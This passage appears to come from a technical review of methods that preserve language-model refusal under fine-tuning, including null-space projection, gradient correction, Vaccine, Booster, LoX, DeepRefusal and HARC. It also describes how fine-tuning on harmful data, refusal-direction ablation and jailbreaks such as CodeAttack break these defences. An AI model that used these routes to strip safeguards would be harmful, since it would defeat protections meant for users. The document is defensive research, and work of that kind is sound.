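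Both methods did much worse in a later test by a different team, in which *ASCENT* (Qi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on four harmless tasks. Averaged over the tasks, attack success rose from 24.0% to 33.5% with plain fine-tuning, 32.1% with SaLoRA and 30.3% with GuardSpace, so SaLoRA prevented about a seventh of the increase and GuardSpace about a third. On news classification, attack success reached 39.0% with plain fine-tuning, 38.0% with SaLoRA and 37.0% with GuardSpace. Both methods did somewhat better on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model. Qi and colleagues were testing competitors to their own method, and they gave all the LoRA-based methods a rank of 32, whereas GuardSpace's own tests used 128. Even so, the gap between these results and the original ones is large enough to suggest that the original results depend a good deal on the models, prompts and settings.

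Kim and colleagues instead rewrite each weight matrix in coordinates given by the covariance matrix's eigenvectors, then freeze the 10% of coefficients that most affect the model's loss on safe refusals. After fine-tuning Llama 2 7B on GSM8K, the average attack success rate was 6.9%, compared with 20.8% for plain fine-tuning. Freezing the most sensitive weights in the ordinary coordinates gave 9.2%, so most of the benefit came from freezing sensitive weights, and the change of coordinates added a little. Task accuracy was 39.0% with the new coordinates, 40.4% with the ordinary ones and 41.2% with no freezing.

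### CWAC

In *Preventing Safety Drift in Large Language Models*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine null-space projection with a penalty on hidden states. They call the method coupled weight and activation constraints (CWAC) and apply it to full fine-tuning instead of LoRA.

The weight constraint applies only to the output matrix of the feed-forward network in each of the middle layers. Peng and colleagues record this matrix's inputs while the aligned model refuses harmful prompts, compute the covariance matrix of these inputs, and keep the eigenvectors with eigenvalues below a threshold. During training, they multiply the matrix's gradient by the projector built from these eigenvectors.

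The activation constraint acts on features from a sparse autoencoder, which one version of CAFT also uses. Peng and colleagues train it on about 100 million tokens, 70% of them from harmful prompts that the aligned model refuses, and select the 100 features most closely tied to safety. At each training step, they run a batch of harmful prompts through the current model and penalise changes in these features:

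$$L = L_{\text{task}} + \lambda\,\frac{1}{B}\sum_{b=1}^{B}\lVert z_b - z_b^{0}\rVert^2$$

Here z_b contains the current feature values for prompt b, z_b⁰ contains their values in the aligned model, and B is the number of harmful prompts in the batch. This penalty measures movement on harmful prompts, whereas ProCon measures it on the training examples.

Peng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on harmless data for sentiment labelling, news classification and GSM8K. The average harmful score was 52.5% with plain fine-tuning and 10.8% with CWAC, and average task accuracy was about 85% in both cases. Harmful scores also fell to about 10% on Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, but only to 24.2% on Mistral 7B.

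The accuracy figure deserves some caution. It includes GSM8K scores of 70.8% for plain fine-tuning and 72.6% for CWAC, but Kim and colleagues reached only 41.2% with full fine-tuning of the same model. Differences in training data or scoring might explain part of the gap, but probably not all of it.

CWAC became less effective when Peng and colleagues mixed harmful examples into the sentiment data:

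| Harmful share of the data | Harmful score, plain fine-tuning | Harmful score, CWAC | Task accuracy, CWAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 72.7% | 10.5% | 94.3% |
| 10% | 78.9% | 20.0% | 94.3% |
| 20% | 74.9% | 22.6% | 93.9% |
| 50% | 82.0% | 30.8% | 94.1% |

The harmful score roughly tripled from the first row to the last but stayed far below that of plain fine-tuning. On Llama 3 8B with GSM8K, it rose only from 7.8% to 10.0% as the harmful share increased from 5% to 20%.

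They also tested each constraint alone in a separate set of runs on harmless data. The harmful scores below are averages over the three tasks.

| Model | Plain fine-tuning | Projection only | Feature penalty only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 50.2% | 14.5% | 19.6% | 12.8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.2% | 17.1% | 19.7% | 10.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 64.8% | 19.2% | 31.9% | 23.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 48.7% | 17.0% | 20.0% | 10.1% |

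Two averages that Peng and colleagues report do not match their task scores. For projection alone on Llama 2, they report 17.8%, but the three task scores average 14.5%.

Projection did better than the feature penalty on all four models. Adding the penalty to projection clearly helped on Llama 3 and Gemma and made little difference on Llama 2. On Mistral, projection alone was safer than the combination.

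The projection in CWAC may also be inexact in practice. The published algorithm projects the gradient, but the experiments use AdamW, an optimiser that rescales each entry of the gradient by its recent size. In the two-coordinate example, AdamW's first step would turn a projected gradient of (4, −2) into roughly (1, −1), before multiplication by the learning rate. Its dot product with the recorded input (1, 2) is then −1 instead of 0. Unless the code projects again after the rescaling, the update leaves the null space. GuardSpace avoids this problem because its projector is part of the layer.

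### Whether weight constraints can be enough

Peng and colleagues argue that no constraint on weights alone can preserve safety. They start from an approximation for how far a layer's output moves during fine-tuning:

$$\Delta y \approx f'(W_0h_0) \odot (W_0\,\Delta h + \Delta W\,h_0)$$

The layer's original weights and input are W₀ and h₀, f′ is the slope of its activation function, and ⊙ multiplies vectors entry by entry. The paper argues that even if ΔW is close to zero, the output can still change a lot because the input may shift by Δh.

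On a fixed prompt, a layer's input can change only if the token embeddings or an earlier layer's output changes. If the embeddings stay the same and the null-space constraint holds exactly in the first layer, that layer's output is unchanged, so the second layer receives its original input. The same reasoning applies to every later layer. Exact null-space constraints on every trained matrix would therefore preserve every hidden state and the model's output on the recorded prompt, so no separate constraint on activations would be necessary.

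The formal version of their argument has a similar gap. Peng and colleagues derive an upper limit on how far the output moves and say that making it small requires both a small ΔW and a small Δh. An upper limit can show that the two constraints are sufficient, but not that both are necessary. Null-space projection doesn't require a small ΔW, since even a large update can leave the outputs for the recorded inputs unchanged.

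The argument applies much better to CWAC's own weight constraint than to weight constraints in general. CWAC projects one matrix in each middle layer and leaves the attention matrices, the rest of the feed-forward network and the other layers free to change. The inputs to the constrained matrices can therefore shift, and a penalty on activations can correct that shift. GuardSpace projects the adapters, and the projector alone reduced its harmful score from 56.0% to 5.2% without any penalty on activations.

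Even with every trained matrix constrained, exact preservation applies only to the tokens a defender recorded. If the defender records just the tokens of a harmful prompt, the constraint fixes the probabilities for the first token of the reply. Later probabilities also depend on the reply so far, which is new input, so preserving a full refusal requires recording the reply too, as SaLoRA does when it builds its filter from prompts with safe replies.

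There is no exact guarantee for unrecorded prompts, and if the null space is approximate, the update can also change a layer's outputs on recorded ones. These changes can add up across layers, because a small change in one layer's output changes the next layer's input, which may then no longer match what the defender recorded. A penalty on activations could help limit this accumulation, which is a better reason to combine the two constraints than the claim that weight constraints can never be enough.

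### SafeGrad

Null-space projection removes any change to the protected outputs, including changes that would have strengthened refusal. Qi and colleagues criticise projection methods for this and argue that a subspace fixed before training becomes outdated as the model changes. SafeGrad (Yi, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by computing a new safety gradient at every step and intervening only when the task gradient opposes it.

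The gradient of a loss is the direction in weight space in which that loss rises fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. SafeGrad computes a task gradient g_task on the customer's data and a safety gradient g_safe on a small set of trusted safety examples. If their dot product is negative, a step that lowers the task loss would raise the safety loss. SafeGrad then removes the conflicting part:

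$$g'_{\text{task}} = g_{\text{task}} - \frac{g_{\text{task}}\cdot g_{\text{safe}}}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

It leaves the task gradient unchanged if there is no conflict. With or without a conflict, it adds the safety gradient, multiplied by a weight ρ (normally 1), and takes the training step.

Suppose the task gradient is (2, −6) and the safety gradient is (1, 1). Their dot product is −4 and the squared length of the safety gradient is 2, so the corrected task gradient is (2, −6) + 2 × (1, 1) = (4, −4), which is at right angles to the safety gradient. Adding the safety gradient gives (5, −3). With a learning rate of 0.1, this step lowers the safety loss by about 0.2. Without this correction, adding the two gradients would give (3, −5), and the step would raise the safety loss by about 0.2.

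The idea comes from earlier work on training one model for several tasks. *NeuronGuard* (2026) also applies it to safety, but chooses at random which of the two gradients to correct, so that the correction doesn't always favor the same objective. It reports conflicts between the gradients in a large fraction of training steps.

For the safety loss, Yi and colleagues use the KL divergence between the next-token probabilities of the aligned model and the model in training. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another, so the model is trained to match the probabilities the aligned model gives to all likely next words, instead of learning one stock refusal.

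When Gemma 3 4B was fine-tuned on sentiment data that was 5% to 25% harmful, the average harmful score was 49.4% with plain fine-tuning and 4.0% with SafeGrad. SafeGrad lowered task accuracy only from 94.3% to 93.7%, and its harmful score stayed between 3.3% and 4.4% at every proportion of harmful data. Results on Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B were similar.

It is less clear how much of this comes from removing conflicts. Yi and colleagues measured an average cosine similarity between the task and safety gradients of 0.02 on harmless data, −0.05 when a quarter of the data was harmful and −0.16 when all of it was. At −0.05, the correction removes a component with 5% of the task gradient's length, and a plain sum of the two gradients would still lower the safety loss unless the task gradient were more than 20 times as long as the safety gradient.

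The safety gradient may well be close to zero near the start of training, because the fine-tuned model is then almost identical to the aligned one and the KL divergence between them is tiny. Simply adding the safety and task gradients would let the model drift until the safety gradient became large enough to resist. SafeGrad's correction depends only on the safety gradient's direction, so it can act sooner. The main tests do not include a run with the same two gradients and no correction, which would show how much this matters. They compare SafeGrad with the common practice of mixing safety examples into the training data, which left a harmful score of 22.8%. However, SafeGrad uses safety examples at every step, so its model gets far more safety training.

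SafeGrad needs very few safety examples. Its harmful score was 4.6% with 10 examples and stayed between 3.5% and 3.9% with 20 to 200. The KL loss is important here, because training towards fixed refusals instead gave a score of 31.5% with 10 examples. *Safety at One Shot* (2026) reports that the gradient from a single refusal example points in much the same direction as the gradient from a whole batch, so extra examples may add little information.

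### SPARD

SafeGrad changes the task gradient before the model takes a step. SPARD, from Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), takes the task step first and then checks whether it has damaged safety. If the loss on a safety example is at or below a threshold τ, the new weights θ⁺ stand. Otherwise SPARD moves them back towards the region where the model is safe:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta^{+} - \frac{L_{\text{safe}}(\theta^{+}) - \tau}{\lVert g_{\text{safe}}\rVert^2}\,g_{\text{safe}}$$

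This is the shortest move that brings the safety loss down to the threshold, assuming the loss is linear nearby. For example, if the safety loss after the task step is 0.5, the threshold is 0.2 and the safety gradient is (1, 2), the multiplier is (0.5 − 0.2) / (1² + 2²) = 0.06. The weights move by −0.06 × (1, 2) = (−0.06, −0.12), which should lower the loss by 0.06 × 5 = 0.3.

Chen and colleagues cap the multiplier at the learning rate, 0.00005. In the example, the capped step would lower the loss by only 0.00025. A capped step would reach the threshold only if the safety gradient had a length of about 77, so the cap probably applies most of the time. When the cap applies, SPARD takes an ordinary training step on a safety example, but only if the safety loss is too high. Removing the cap lowered average attack success from 9.5% to 5.0%, but reduced task accuracy from 85.8% to 81.9%.

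Chen and colleagues fine-tuned two models on GSM8K-style maths problems and added harmful examples equal to 10% of the task data. The table shows average attack success over four such attacks, followed by task accuracy.

| Training | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|
| None (aligned model) | 19.0% / 77.7% | 30.6% / 62.3% |
| Plain fine-tuning | 87.9% / 86.8% | 91.4% / 72.3% |
| SafeGrad | 30.2% / 85.7% | 71.8% / 64.3% |
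| SPARD | 9.5% / 85.8% | 12.1% / 71.2% |

SafeGrad did much worse here than in its own paper, especially on Llama. Chen and colleagues used a learning rate five times as high, different attacks, and a different rule for scoring answers. SafeGrad's earlier stability across different shares of harmful data therefore doesn't carry over to all training conditions. One possible reason is that its correction guarantees an improvement only for very small steps and only on the safety examples in the current batch.

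SPARD's models complied with fewer harmful requests than the aligned models did, so the method strengthened refusal as well as preserving it. This may also make the models refuse more harmless requests.

Chen and colleagues also favour safety examples that resemble the fine-tuning data but differ from one another, and they use 3% as many safety examples as fine-tuning examples. In a test with one type of attack, attack success was 68.8% when the safety examples were unlike the fine-tuning data and 11.4% when they were fairly similar to it. It rose to 16.6% when the safety examples were nearly all alike. With random selection, average attack success against SPARD on Qwen was 15.9%, still well below the 30.2% against SafeGrad.

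Choosing safety examples that resemble the contaminated data may work better in these tests than it would for a real provider. The safety examples come from the same four datasets as the harmful training examples and the test prompts, so the selection could pick out safe answers to nearly the same requests that the attack uses. A provider facing an unfamiliar type of harmful data would have no such close matches.

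### The cost of extra gradients

The extra computation in SaLoRA and GuardSpace happens mainly before training. CWAC takes about 6.5 hours to train the sparse autoencoder and 18 minutes to compute the projectors. Both steps are done only once per model, and CWAC then adds less than 10% to each fine-tuning run.

SafeGrad computes a second gradient at every step, and its KL loss also requires running the aligned model. Yi and colleagues measured memory multiplied by time, which came to 7.3 gigabyte-hours for plain fine-tuning and 27.7 for SafeGrad. A lighter version, which trains towards fixed refusals instead of the aligned model's probabilities, used 14.4, but its harmful score was 11.7%, compared with 4.4% for the full version. *Training Data Selection with Gradient Orthogonality for Efficient Domain Adaptation* (2026) estimates that methods of this kind often need two to three times the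 resources of ordinary training and describes them as impractical for very large models.

Chen and colleagues measured only running time. SafeGrad added 54% to a run of about four hours, while SPARD added 8%. SPARD checks one safety example after each task step and computes a safety gradient only if the loss is above the threshold, so a run that stays safe avoids most of the extra computation.

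## Preparing the model before fine-tuning begins

A provider can also harden the aligned model once, before any customer uploads data, and then fine-tune it in the ordinary way for everyone. This saves computation on every job and avoids inspecting data that may be private. Hardening the model in advance is also the only option when the provider won't control training, such as when it releases open weights. As Perin, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *LoX*, someone who wants to remove refusal has no reason to repair it afterwards.

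The provider has to prepare the model for fine-tuning it can't see. Vaccine and Booster simulate the damage from fine-tuning during alignment training, so that the model learns to withstand it. LoX and HARC strengthen directions that seem to encode safety. DeepRefusal randomly removes the refusal direction during training so that the model learns to refuse without it.

### Vaccine

*Vaccine* (Huang, Hu and Liu, 2024) fine-tuned a safety-trained Llama 2 7B on sentiment data with growing shares of harmful examples, then measured embedding drift in the attention layers' outputs on the provider's safety data. Both drift and the model's loss on the safety data grew with the harmful share. Within a single run, drift began to climb after about 1,000 training steps and the loss after about 1,500. The paper concludes that drift is probably why refusal breaks down, because the shifted hidden states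 no longer carry the right information about the prompt.

The timing fits this explanation but doesn't establish it. Drift and the loss of refusal could both result from the same weight update without one causing the other. Later evidence also suggests that one can occur without the other.

Vaccine shifts the hidden states on purpose during alignment training and teaches the model to refuse anyway. Its objective is

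$$\min_{w}\ \max_{\lVert\epsilon\rVert\le\rho}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} L(x_i, y_i;\, w, \epsilon)$$

where x_i is a harmful prompt, y_i is a safe answer to it and w is the model's weights. The shift ε consists of one vector for each layer, which Vaccine adds to that layer's output, and the combined length of these vectors can be at most ρ. The inner maximum finds the shift that makes the safe answers least probable. The outer minimum adjusts the weights so that the safe answers stay probable despite that shift.

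Finding the exact worst case would take too long, so Vaccine treats the loss as linear in the shift. If g_l is the gradient of the loss with respect to the hidden states at layer l, the worst shift at that layer is

$$\epsilon_l = \rho\,\frac{g_l}{\lVert (g_1,\dots,g_L)\rVert}$$

Suppose a model has two layers, with gradients (0.3, 0) and (0, 0.4). Their combined length is 0.5. If ρ is 2, the shifts are (1.2, 0) and (0, 1.6), which raise the loss by about 1.2 × 0.3 + 1.6 × 0.4 = 1. Under the linear approximation, no other shift with a combined length of 2 would raise it more.

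Each training step takes two passes through the model. The first computes the gradients, which determine the shift, and the second runs the same examples with the shift in place to compute the weight update. On Llama 2 7B, this nearly doubled the time per step, from 0.37 to 0.73 seconds, and barely changed memory use.

Aiming the shift at the worst case worked better than adding random noise. With the worst-case shift at ρ = 2, the fine-tuned model had a harmful score of 49.0% and a task accuracy of 93.6%. When Huang and colleagues used random noise instead, accuracy had already fallen to 73.8% at a noise level that left the harmful score at 56.0%.

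Vaccine reduced the harmful score modestly in the 2024 tests. With 5% harmful data, the score after fine-tuning was 52.6% for a model with ordinary alignment training and 42.8% for one trained with Vaccine. With 20% harmful data, the scores were 60.0% and 56.6%. The two models' task accuracy differed by no more than two points in these tests.

These models were also not very safe to begin with. Before any customer fine-tuning, the Vaccine model gave unsafe answers to 43.8% of harmful prompts. After fine-tuning on harmless data alone, its harmful score was about six points lower than the ordinary model's. As the harmful share of the data rose from zero to 20%, the harmful score rose by 14.2 points with Vaccine and 11.4 without it. Vaccine therefore resisted small amounts of harmful data well, but much of its advantage at higher shares existed before any harmful data was added.

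### Choosing which layers to perturb

In a follow-up test that started from safer models, *Targeted Vaccine* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2024) found that perturbing only some layers can work better than perturbing all of them. Llama 2's harmful score after fine-tuning was 14.6% when only about the first 20 of its 32 layers were perturbed, compared with 23.8% when all of them were.

Their method, T-Vaccine, selects layers without trying every combination. It runs the model on harmful prompts with harmful answers and measures the length s_l of the gradient at each layer, on the assumption that a long gradient marks a layer that matters for safety. It then picks layers at random with probabilities

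$$p_l = \frac{s_l}{\sum_j s_j}$$

At each training step, T-Vaccine normally picks eight layers, perturbs and trains them, and freezes the rest. It samples layers with probabilities proportional to their gradient lengths, so if there were only three layers, with lengths of 6, 3 and 1, their probabilities would be 60%, 30% and 10%. It updates these probabilities periodically as the model changes.

Freezing layers saves memory because their activations and gradients don't have to be stored for training. Vaccine needed 34.3 GB for Llama 2 7B, while T-Vaccine needed 23.5 GB, which fits on a 24 GB consumer graphics card. Picking five layers to train saved a little more memory but raised the harmful score from 15.0% to 20.4%. Picking 17 lowered the score only to 14.2% and used 30 GB.

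The table shows harmful scores after Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the prepared models on 1,000 examples of the sentiment task.

| Harmful share of the data | Ordinary alignment | Vaccine | T-Vaccine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
| 5% | 14.4% | 9.2% | 4.4% |
| 10% | 30.9% | 23.8% | 15.0% |
| 20% | 71.9% | 45.7% | 30.3% |
| 40% | 79.2% | 59.9% | 48.3% |

Here the three models were about equally safe without harmful data, so the differences that appear once harmful data is added reflect resistance to it. T-Vaccine's 15.0% with 10% harmful data is close to the 14.6% from perturbing only the early layers. Most of its extra safety therefore probably comes from not perturbing the last layers, and freezing probably mainly saves memory.

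Average accuracy on the sentiment task was 94.4% with ordinary alignment and about 92% with either Vaccine or T-Vaccine. Accuracy fell more on the GSM8K maths problems, from 17.6% to 14.0% with either defence. But the harmful score on that task also fell, from 69.7% to 34.3% with Vaccine and 18.0% with T-Vaccine.

### Booster

Booster, released later in 2024 by a team that overlaps with Vaccine's, simulates a change in the weights instead of a shift in the hidden states. Huang and colleagues tracked the harmful loss, which is low when the model assigns high probability to harmful answers. Fine-tuning on harmful data reduced this loss quickly, even on harmful examples that were not in the training data, while fine-tuning on sentiment data slightly raised it. They call a training step on harmful data a harmful perturbation and think it probably causes the damage to the model's safety.

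Booster trains the aligned model so that such a step achieves little. If f is the loss on safe answers and h is the harmful loss, it minimises

$$f(w) + \lambda\left(h(w) - h\!\left(w - \alpha\frac{\nabla h(w)}{\lVert\nabla h(w)\rVert}\right)\right)$$

The expression inside the inner brackets is the weights after one simulated step of size α on harmful data. The penalty is λ times the drop in harmful loss from that step. If the step lowers the harmful loss from 3.0 to 2.4, the penalty is 0.6λ. A model whose harmful loss goes from 2.0 to 1.9 has a penalty of only 0.1λ, even though it assigns harmful answers a higher probability to begin with. The penalty only slows the learning of harmful answers, so Booster relies on the ordinary safety loss f to keep the model refusing.

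An exact gradient of the penalty would require second derivatives, which are expensive for a large model. Booster omits them and uses the difference between two ordinary gradients:

$$\nabla f(w) + \lambda\left(\nabla h(w) - \nabla h(\tilde w)\right)$$

Here w̃ is the weights after the simulated step. The omitted part describes how the step's direction changes as the weights change. Leaving it out should matter little if the step is short, because the step already points where the harmful loss falls fastest, and turning it slightly barely changes how much the loss falls. Each update takes three passes, one on safety data and two on harmful data.

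For a short step, the drop is roughly α times the length of the harmful gradient, so Booster in effect searches for weights around which the harmful loss is nearly flat. The loss may no longer be flat after the hundreds or thousands of steps in a real fine-tuning run.

Huang and colleagues reported that Booster's average harmful scores were up to 17.3 points lower than Vaccine's and up to 20.1 points lower than those of RepNoise, another 2024 method, which is designed to turn the hidden states of harmful answers into noise. Task accuracy was about the same. However, Booster's alignment training used 5,000 harmful examples from the same distribution as those they later mixed into the customer's data, and in practice a customer's harmful examples might be less similar to the provider's. Booster and Vaccine both look weaker in a 2026 comparison, where harmful scores were near 62% with either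 method and 71% with plain fine-tuning.

### VaccineBooster

Vaccine and Booster act on different parts of the model, so a provider could use both. *Safer Content or Firmer Refusals?* (from September 2026) combines them in one training step, in a method called VaccineBooster:

1. Compute the gradient on a batch of harmful examples.
2. Take a simulated step on that batch, compute the harmful gradient again, and restore the original weights.
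3. Run a batch of safety examples to find the worst-case shift in the attention layers' outputs.
4. Run the safety batch again with the shift in place to get the safety gradient.
5. Add the difference between the two harmful gradients, multiplied by λ, to the safety gradient, and update the weights.

This takes about four passes per step, compared with one for ordinary alignment training. For the same ρ, the shift is larger than in the original Vaccine because VaccineBooster scales it to length ρ at each layer separately instead of across all layers together. With 32 layers, a ρ of 2 gives a combined length of about 11.

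The test fine-tuned Llama 2 7B for one pass on 500 harmful examples, with no ordinary task data to disguise the attack. One measure of safety was the refusal rate, the share of answers that contain a phrase such as "I cannot". The other was the moderation score, the rating from 0 (safest) to 1 that OpenAI's moderation tool gives to the content of an answer.

Refusal-phrase matching and safety classifiers can disagree, as the earlier comparison showed. For example, when Huang and colleagues asked their Vaccine model for the scariest way to discipline a dog, it recommended praise and treats, which is safe advice but not a refusal.

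All the models refused every harmful prompt before the attack. The table shows the results after the attack, including a repeat run of the combined method with identical settings.

| Alignment training | Refusal rate | Moderation score |
|---|---|---|
| Shift in hidden states only | 30% | 0.411 |
| Simulated harmful step only | 50% | 0.401 |
| Both (VaccineBooster) | 20% | 0.315 |
| Both, repeat run | 40% | 0.329 |

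The combination produced the safest content, and the simulated harmful step alone preserved the most refusals. The proposed explanation is that shifting hidden states affects the model's word choice, while limiting the effect of harmful steps preserves refusal behaviour as a whole, including its usual wording. If so, a provider could adjust the strengths ρ and λ to favour safer content or firmer refusals.

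The runs that varied these strengths support only part of this:

| ρ | λ | Refusal rate | Moderation score | Answers flagged as unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.001 | 40% | 0.340 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.001 | 20% | 0.352 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.001 | 40% | 0.329 | 40% |
| 4 | 0.001 | 40% | 0.221 | 30% |
| 2 | 0.0001 | 30% | 0.362 | 50% |
| 2 | 0.01 | 30% | 0.338 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.1 | 30% | 0.283 | 20% |

A larger ρ did tend to make the content safer. But λ, which should have controlled refusals, had no clear effect on them, and its highest setting also made the content safer. So only one run supports the claim that Booster's part of the method protects refusals.

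That run is weak evidence because the test had only ten prompts. Refusal rates of 50% and 20% mean five refusals and two, and a gap at least that large would occur by chance about a third of the time. Two identical runs of VaccineBooster differed by two answers. The study also has no model with ordinary alignment training for comparison, so it can't show whether any of the three methods helped.

### Amplifying the alignment change

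Perin and colleagues prepare the model without any training. Their method, low-rank extrapolation (LoX), starts from the same difference between aligned and base weights that Safe LoRA uses, here written ΔW_align. It finds the few output directions in which alignment changed each weight matrix most and pushes the weights further along them:

$$W_{\text{LoX}} = W_{\text{base}} + \Delta W_{\text{align}} + \alpha\,U_kU_k^{\top}\Delta W_{\text{align}}$$

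Singular value decomposition gives the k strongest output directions, which form the columns of U_k. Suppose alignment changed a matrix with strength 4 in one direction and strength 1 in another. With k = 1 and α = 1.25, LoX raises the stronger change to 4 × 2.25 = 9 and leaves the weaker one at 1. If fine-tuning then reduces the stronger change by 3, a strength of 6 remains, compared with 1 without LoX.

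Perin and colleagues chose k by adding the strongest directions of the alignment change to the base model until it was as safe as the aligned one. Six directions per matrix were enough for their main Llama 2 7B model, and three were enough for the others.

They argue that fine-tuning damages safety by counteracting these directions. As evidence, they report that the share of the total weight change lying in the strongest directions fell after fine-tuning, for example from 0.39 to 0.22 for the ten strongest. But this share falls even if fine-tuning leaves the safety part untouched. If the alignment change has length 4 inside the chosen directions and 3 outside, its total length is 5 and the share is 0.8. Adding a change of length 12 in an unrelated direction raises the total length to 13 and cuts the share to 0.31, although the length inside the chosen directions is still 4.

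LoX was designed to resist fine-tuning, and the tests cover fine-tuning on both harmless and harmful data. The table shows attack success on 100 harmful prompts, counting an attack as successful only if a judge gave the answer the worst of five ratings. The last column shows results for a defence that mixes safety examples into the customer's data, which requires control over the training.

| Fine-tuning data | No defence | LoX | Safety examples |
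|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 11% | 0% | 0% |
| Alpaca | 32% | 9% | 4% |
| Dolly | 52% | 7% | 0% |
| 10 examples of total obedience | 84.3% | 42.3% | 14% |
| 100 harmful examples | 63% | 9% | 57% |

LoX barely affected learning on GSM8K, where accuracy was 36.5% with it and 37.1% without. It also preserved safety far better than adding safety examples did when the fine-tuning data contained 100 harmful examples, although that run used only three safety examples.

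The obedience result averages three runs with attack success of 12%, 38% and 77%, so it is a poor guide to any single run. On a Llama 2 model with about a third as much alignment data, LoX raised the obedience attack's success rate from 69.3% to 81.3%. On Mistral 7B, it reduced attack success after fine-tuning on Alpaca only from 69% to 66%.

Training longer and at a higher learning rate also weakens LoX's protection. Perin and colleagues trained on Dolly for up to six epochs at a higher learning rate and compared the most helpful model from each series. Attack success was 33% with LoX and 60% without it. On GSM8K at the highest learning rate, LoX gave no benefit after one or six epochs and did worse than no defence after two. These results suggest LoX gives the model a larger margin of safety, which enough training can remove.

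Pushing the weights too far breaks the model, which limits how large the margin can be. At an α of 1.5, the main Llama model produced nonsense, such as a promise to check the user's post for soreness. Even at 1.25, its average helpfulness before fine-tuning fell from 2.08 to 1.79 out of 5, and it answered some harmful requests with a bare "No" or "None". One version of Mistral produced nonsense at values above 0.5.

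Perin and colleagues explain the benefit with a map of attack success around the aligned model. Before LoX, the model sits in a narrow valley, where a modest movement in the fine-tuning direction makes it unsafe. LoX moves it to a wider, flat area. The valley resembles the narrow safety basin that motivates AsFT. However, AsFT keeps updates close to the alignment direction, while LoX uses that direction to move the model away from the edge before fine-tuning.

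### Ablating the refusal direction during training

*Beyond Surface Alignment* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced DeepRefusal, which trains the model to refuse while its refusal direction is partly removed, so the model has to learn other ways to refuse. Concept ablation fine-tuning also removes a direction, but does so to keep training from strengthening it.

For a unit refusal direction r̂, the hidden state h at layer l and token t becomes

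$$h' = h - Q_l\,M_{l,t}\,\hat r\hat r^{\top}h$$

Q and M are each 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. With p at 0.5, DeepRefusal selects half the layers at each step and half the tokens within them, so it removes the direction from about a quarter of the hidden states. In the earlier two-coordinate example, removing the direction changes the harmful prompt's state from (4, 7) to (−0.8, 0.6), and the model has to learn to refuse from that state. Some training examples also begin with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to stop partway through and refuse.

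Xie and colleagues tested Llama 3 8B Instruct against an attack that removes the refusal direction from every hidden state, and counted refusals of harmless prompts:

| Probability p | Attack success | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 77.7% | 20.0% |
| 0.1 | 79.7% | 22.0% |
| 0.3 | 73.5% | 23.5% |
| 0.5 | 3.3% | 28.5% |
| 0.7 | 0.0% | 40.5% |
| 1 | 0.0% | 49.5% |

Protection appears abruptly between 0.3 and 0.5, while the model becomes steadily more reluctant to answer harmless prompts. At 0.5, DeepRefusal also cut the success rate of CodeAttack, a jailbreak that disguises requests as programming tasks, from 87.1% to 0.2%. It had little effect on CodeAttack against Mistral 7B, which still succeeded 73.5% of the time. The Llama model's rating for general conversation fell from 6.89 to 5.94 out of 10.

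The results on Llama 2 7B suggest that refusal can move to a new direction instead of becoming independent of any single direction. The attack of removing the original model's refusal direction no longer worked at all, but when Xie and colleagues recomputed the direction on the defended model and removed it, the attack succeeded 36.9% of the time.

Xie and colleagues explicitly exclude fine-tuning attacks, so their results don't show how long the protection would last under fine-tuning. Removing a direction is a much more limited change than fine-tuning, which can alter every direction at once.

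### HARC and its collapse under fine-tuning

HARC (for "harmfulness-and-refusal coupling") is also mainly a defence against jailbreaks, but it was tested under fine-tuning too. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) build on earlier evidence that models represent the harmfulness of a request separately from the decision to refuse it. They compute the harmfulness direction at the last token of the user's request and the refusal direction at the template token that follows. In the later layers of Llama 3.1 8B, the two directions are nearly at right angles, so a prompt can activate one without the other.

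Jailbreaks exploit this separation in different ways. Prompts that asked the model to play an unrestricted character suppressed the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal intact. PAIR's rewritten requests suppressed only the harmfulness signal, and CodeAttack suppressed both. Under the role-play and PAIR attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was writing its answer, too late to stop it.

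HARC trains the model with LoRA so that both directions activate on harmful prompts. If p_harm and p_ref are the cosine similarities between the hidden states and the two directions, the loss on a harmful prompt is

$$\max(0,\, m - p_{\text{harm}}) + \max(0,\, m - p_{\text{ref}})$$

With a margin m of 0.5, a prompt that scores 0.7 for harmfulness and 0.1 for refusal has a loss of 0.4, all because the refusal score is below the margin. On harmless prompts, the loss penalises any positive score. HARC also applies these losses to the first 32 tokens of the answer, trains on ordinary refusals, and keeps the model's predictions on harmless conversations close to the original predictions. The loss has a separate term for each direction, so it doesn't require either one to trigger the other. Chua and colleagues still found that the two directions became more aligned in the trained layers.

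For the fine-tuning test, they trained defended versions of Llama 3.1 8B on harmful prompts with harmful answers and measured attack success every 20 steps. The table shows about how many harmful examples each defence withstood, next to its results before the attack. The jailbreak score is a judge's average rating over four jailbreaks, rescaled so that 100% is the most harmful.

| Defence | Jailbreak score | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful examples withstood |
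|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0% | 10.9% | – |
| Ordinary refusal training | 15.7% | 23.9% | about 160 |
| HARC | 9.2% | 3.5% | about 160 |
| Circuit Breakers | 12.0% | 11.3% | about 400 |
| RepBend | 7.8% | 87.8% | no collapse |

Circuit Breakers trains the model to move its hidden states on harmful content away from their original values, and RepBend makes similar changes across more layers. RepBend's apparent resistance is weak evidence of robustness, because the model refused nearly everything before the attack began.

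Chua and colleagues attribute HARC's collapse to how narrow its changes are. HARC targets a two-dimensional subspace, which helps it preserve general ability and avoid refusing harmless prompts, but an attacker has to disturb only that small region to undo it. Circuit Breakers alters the whole hidden state at two layers, so an attacker has more to reverse.

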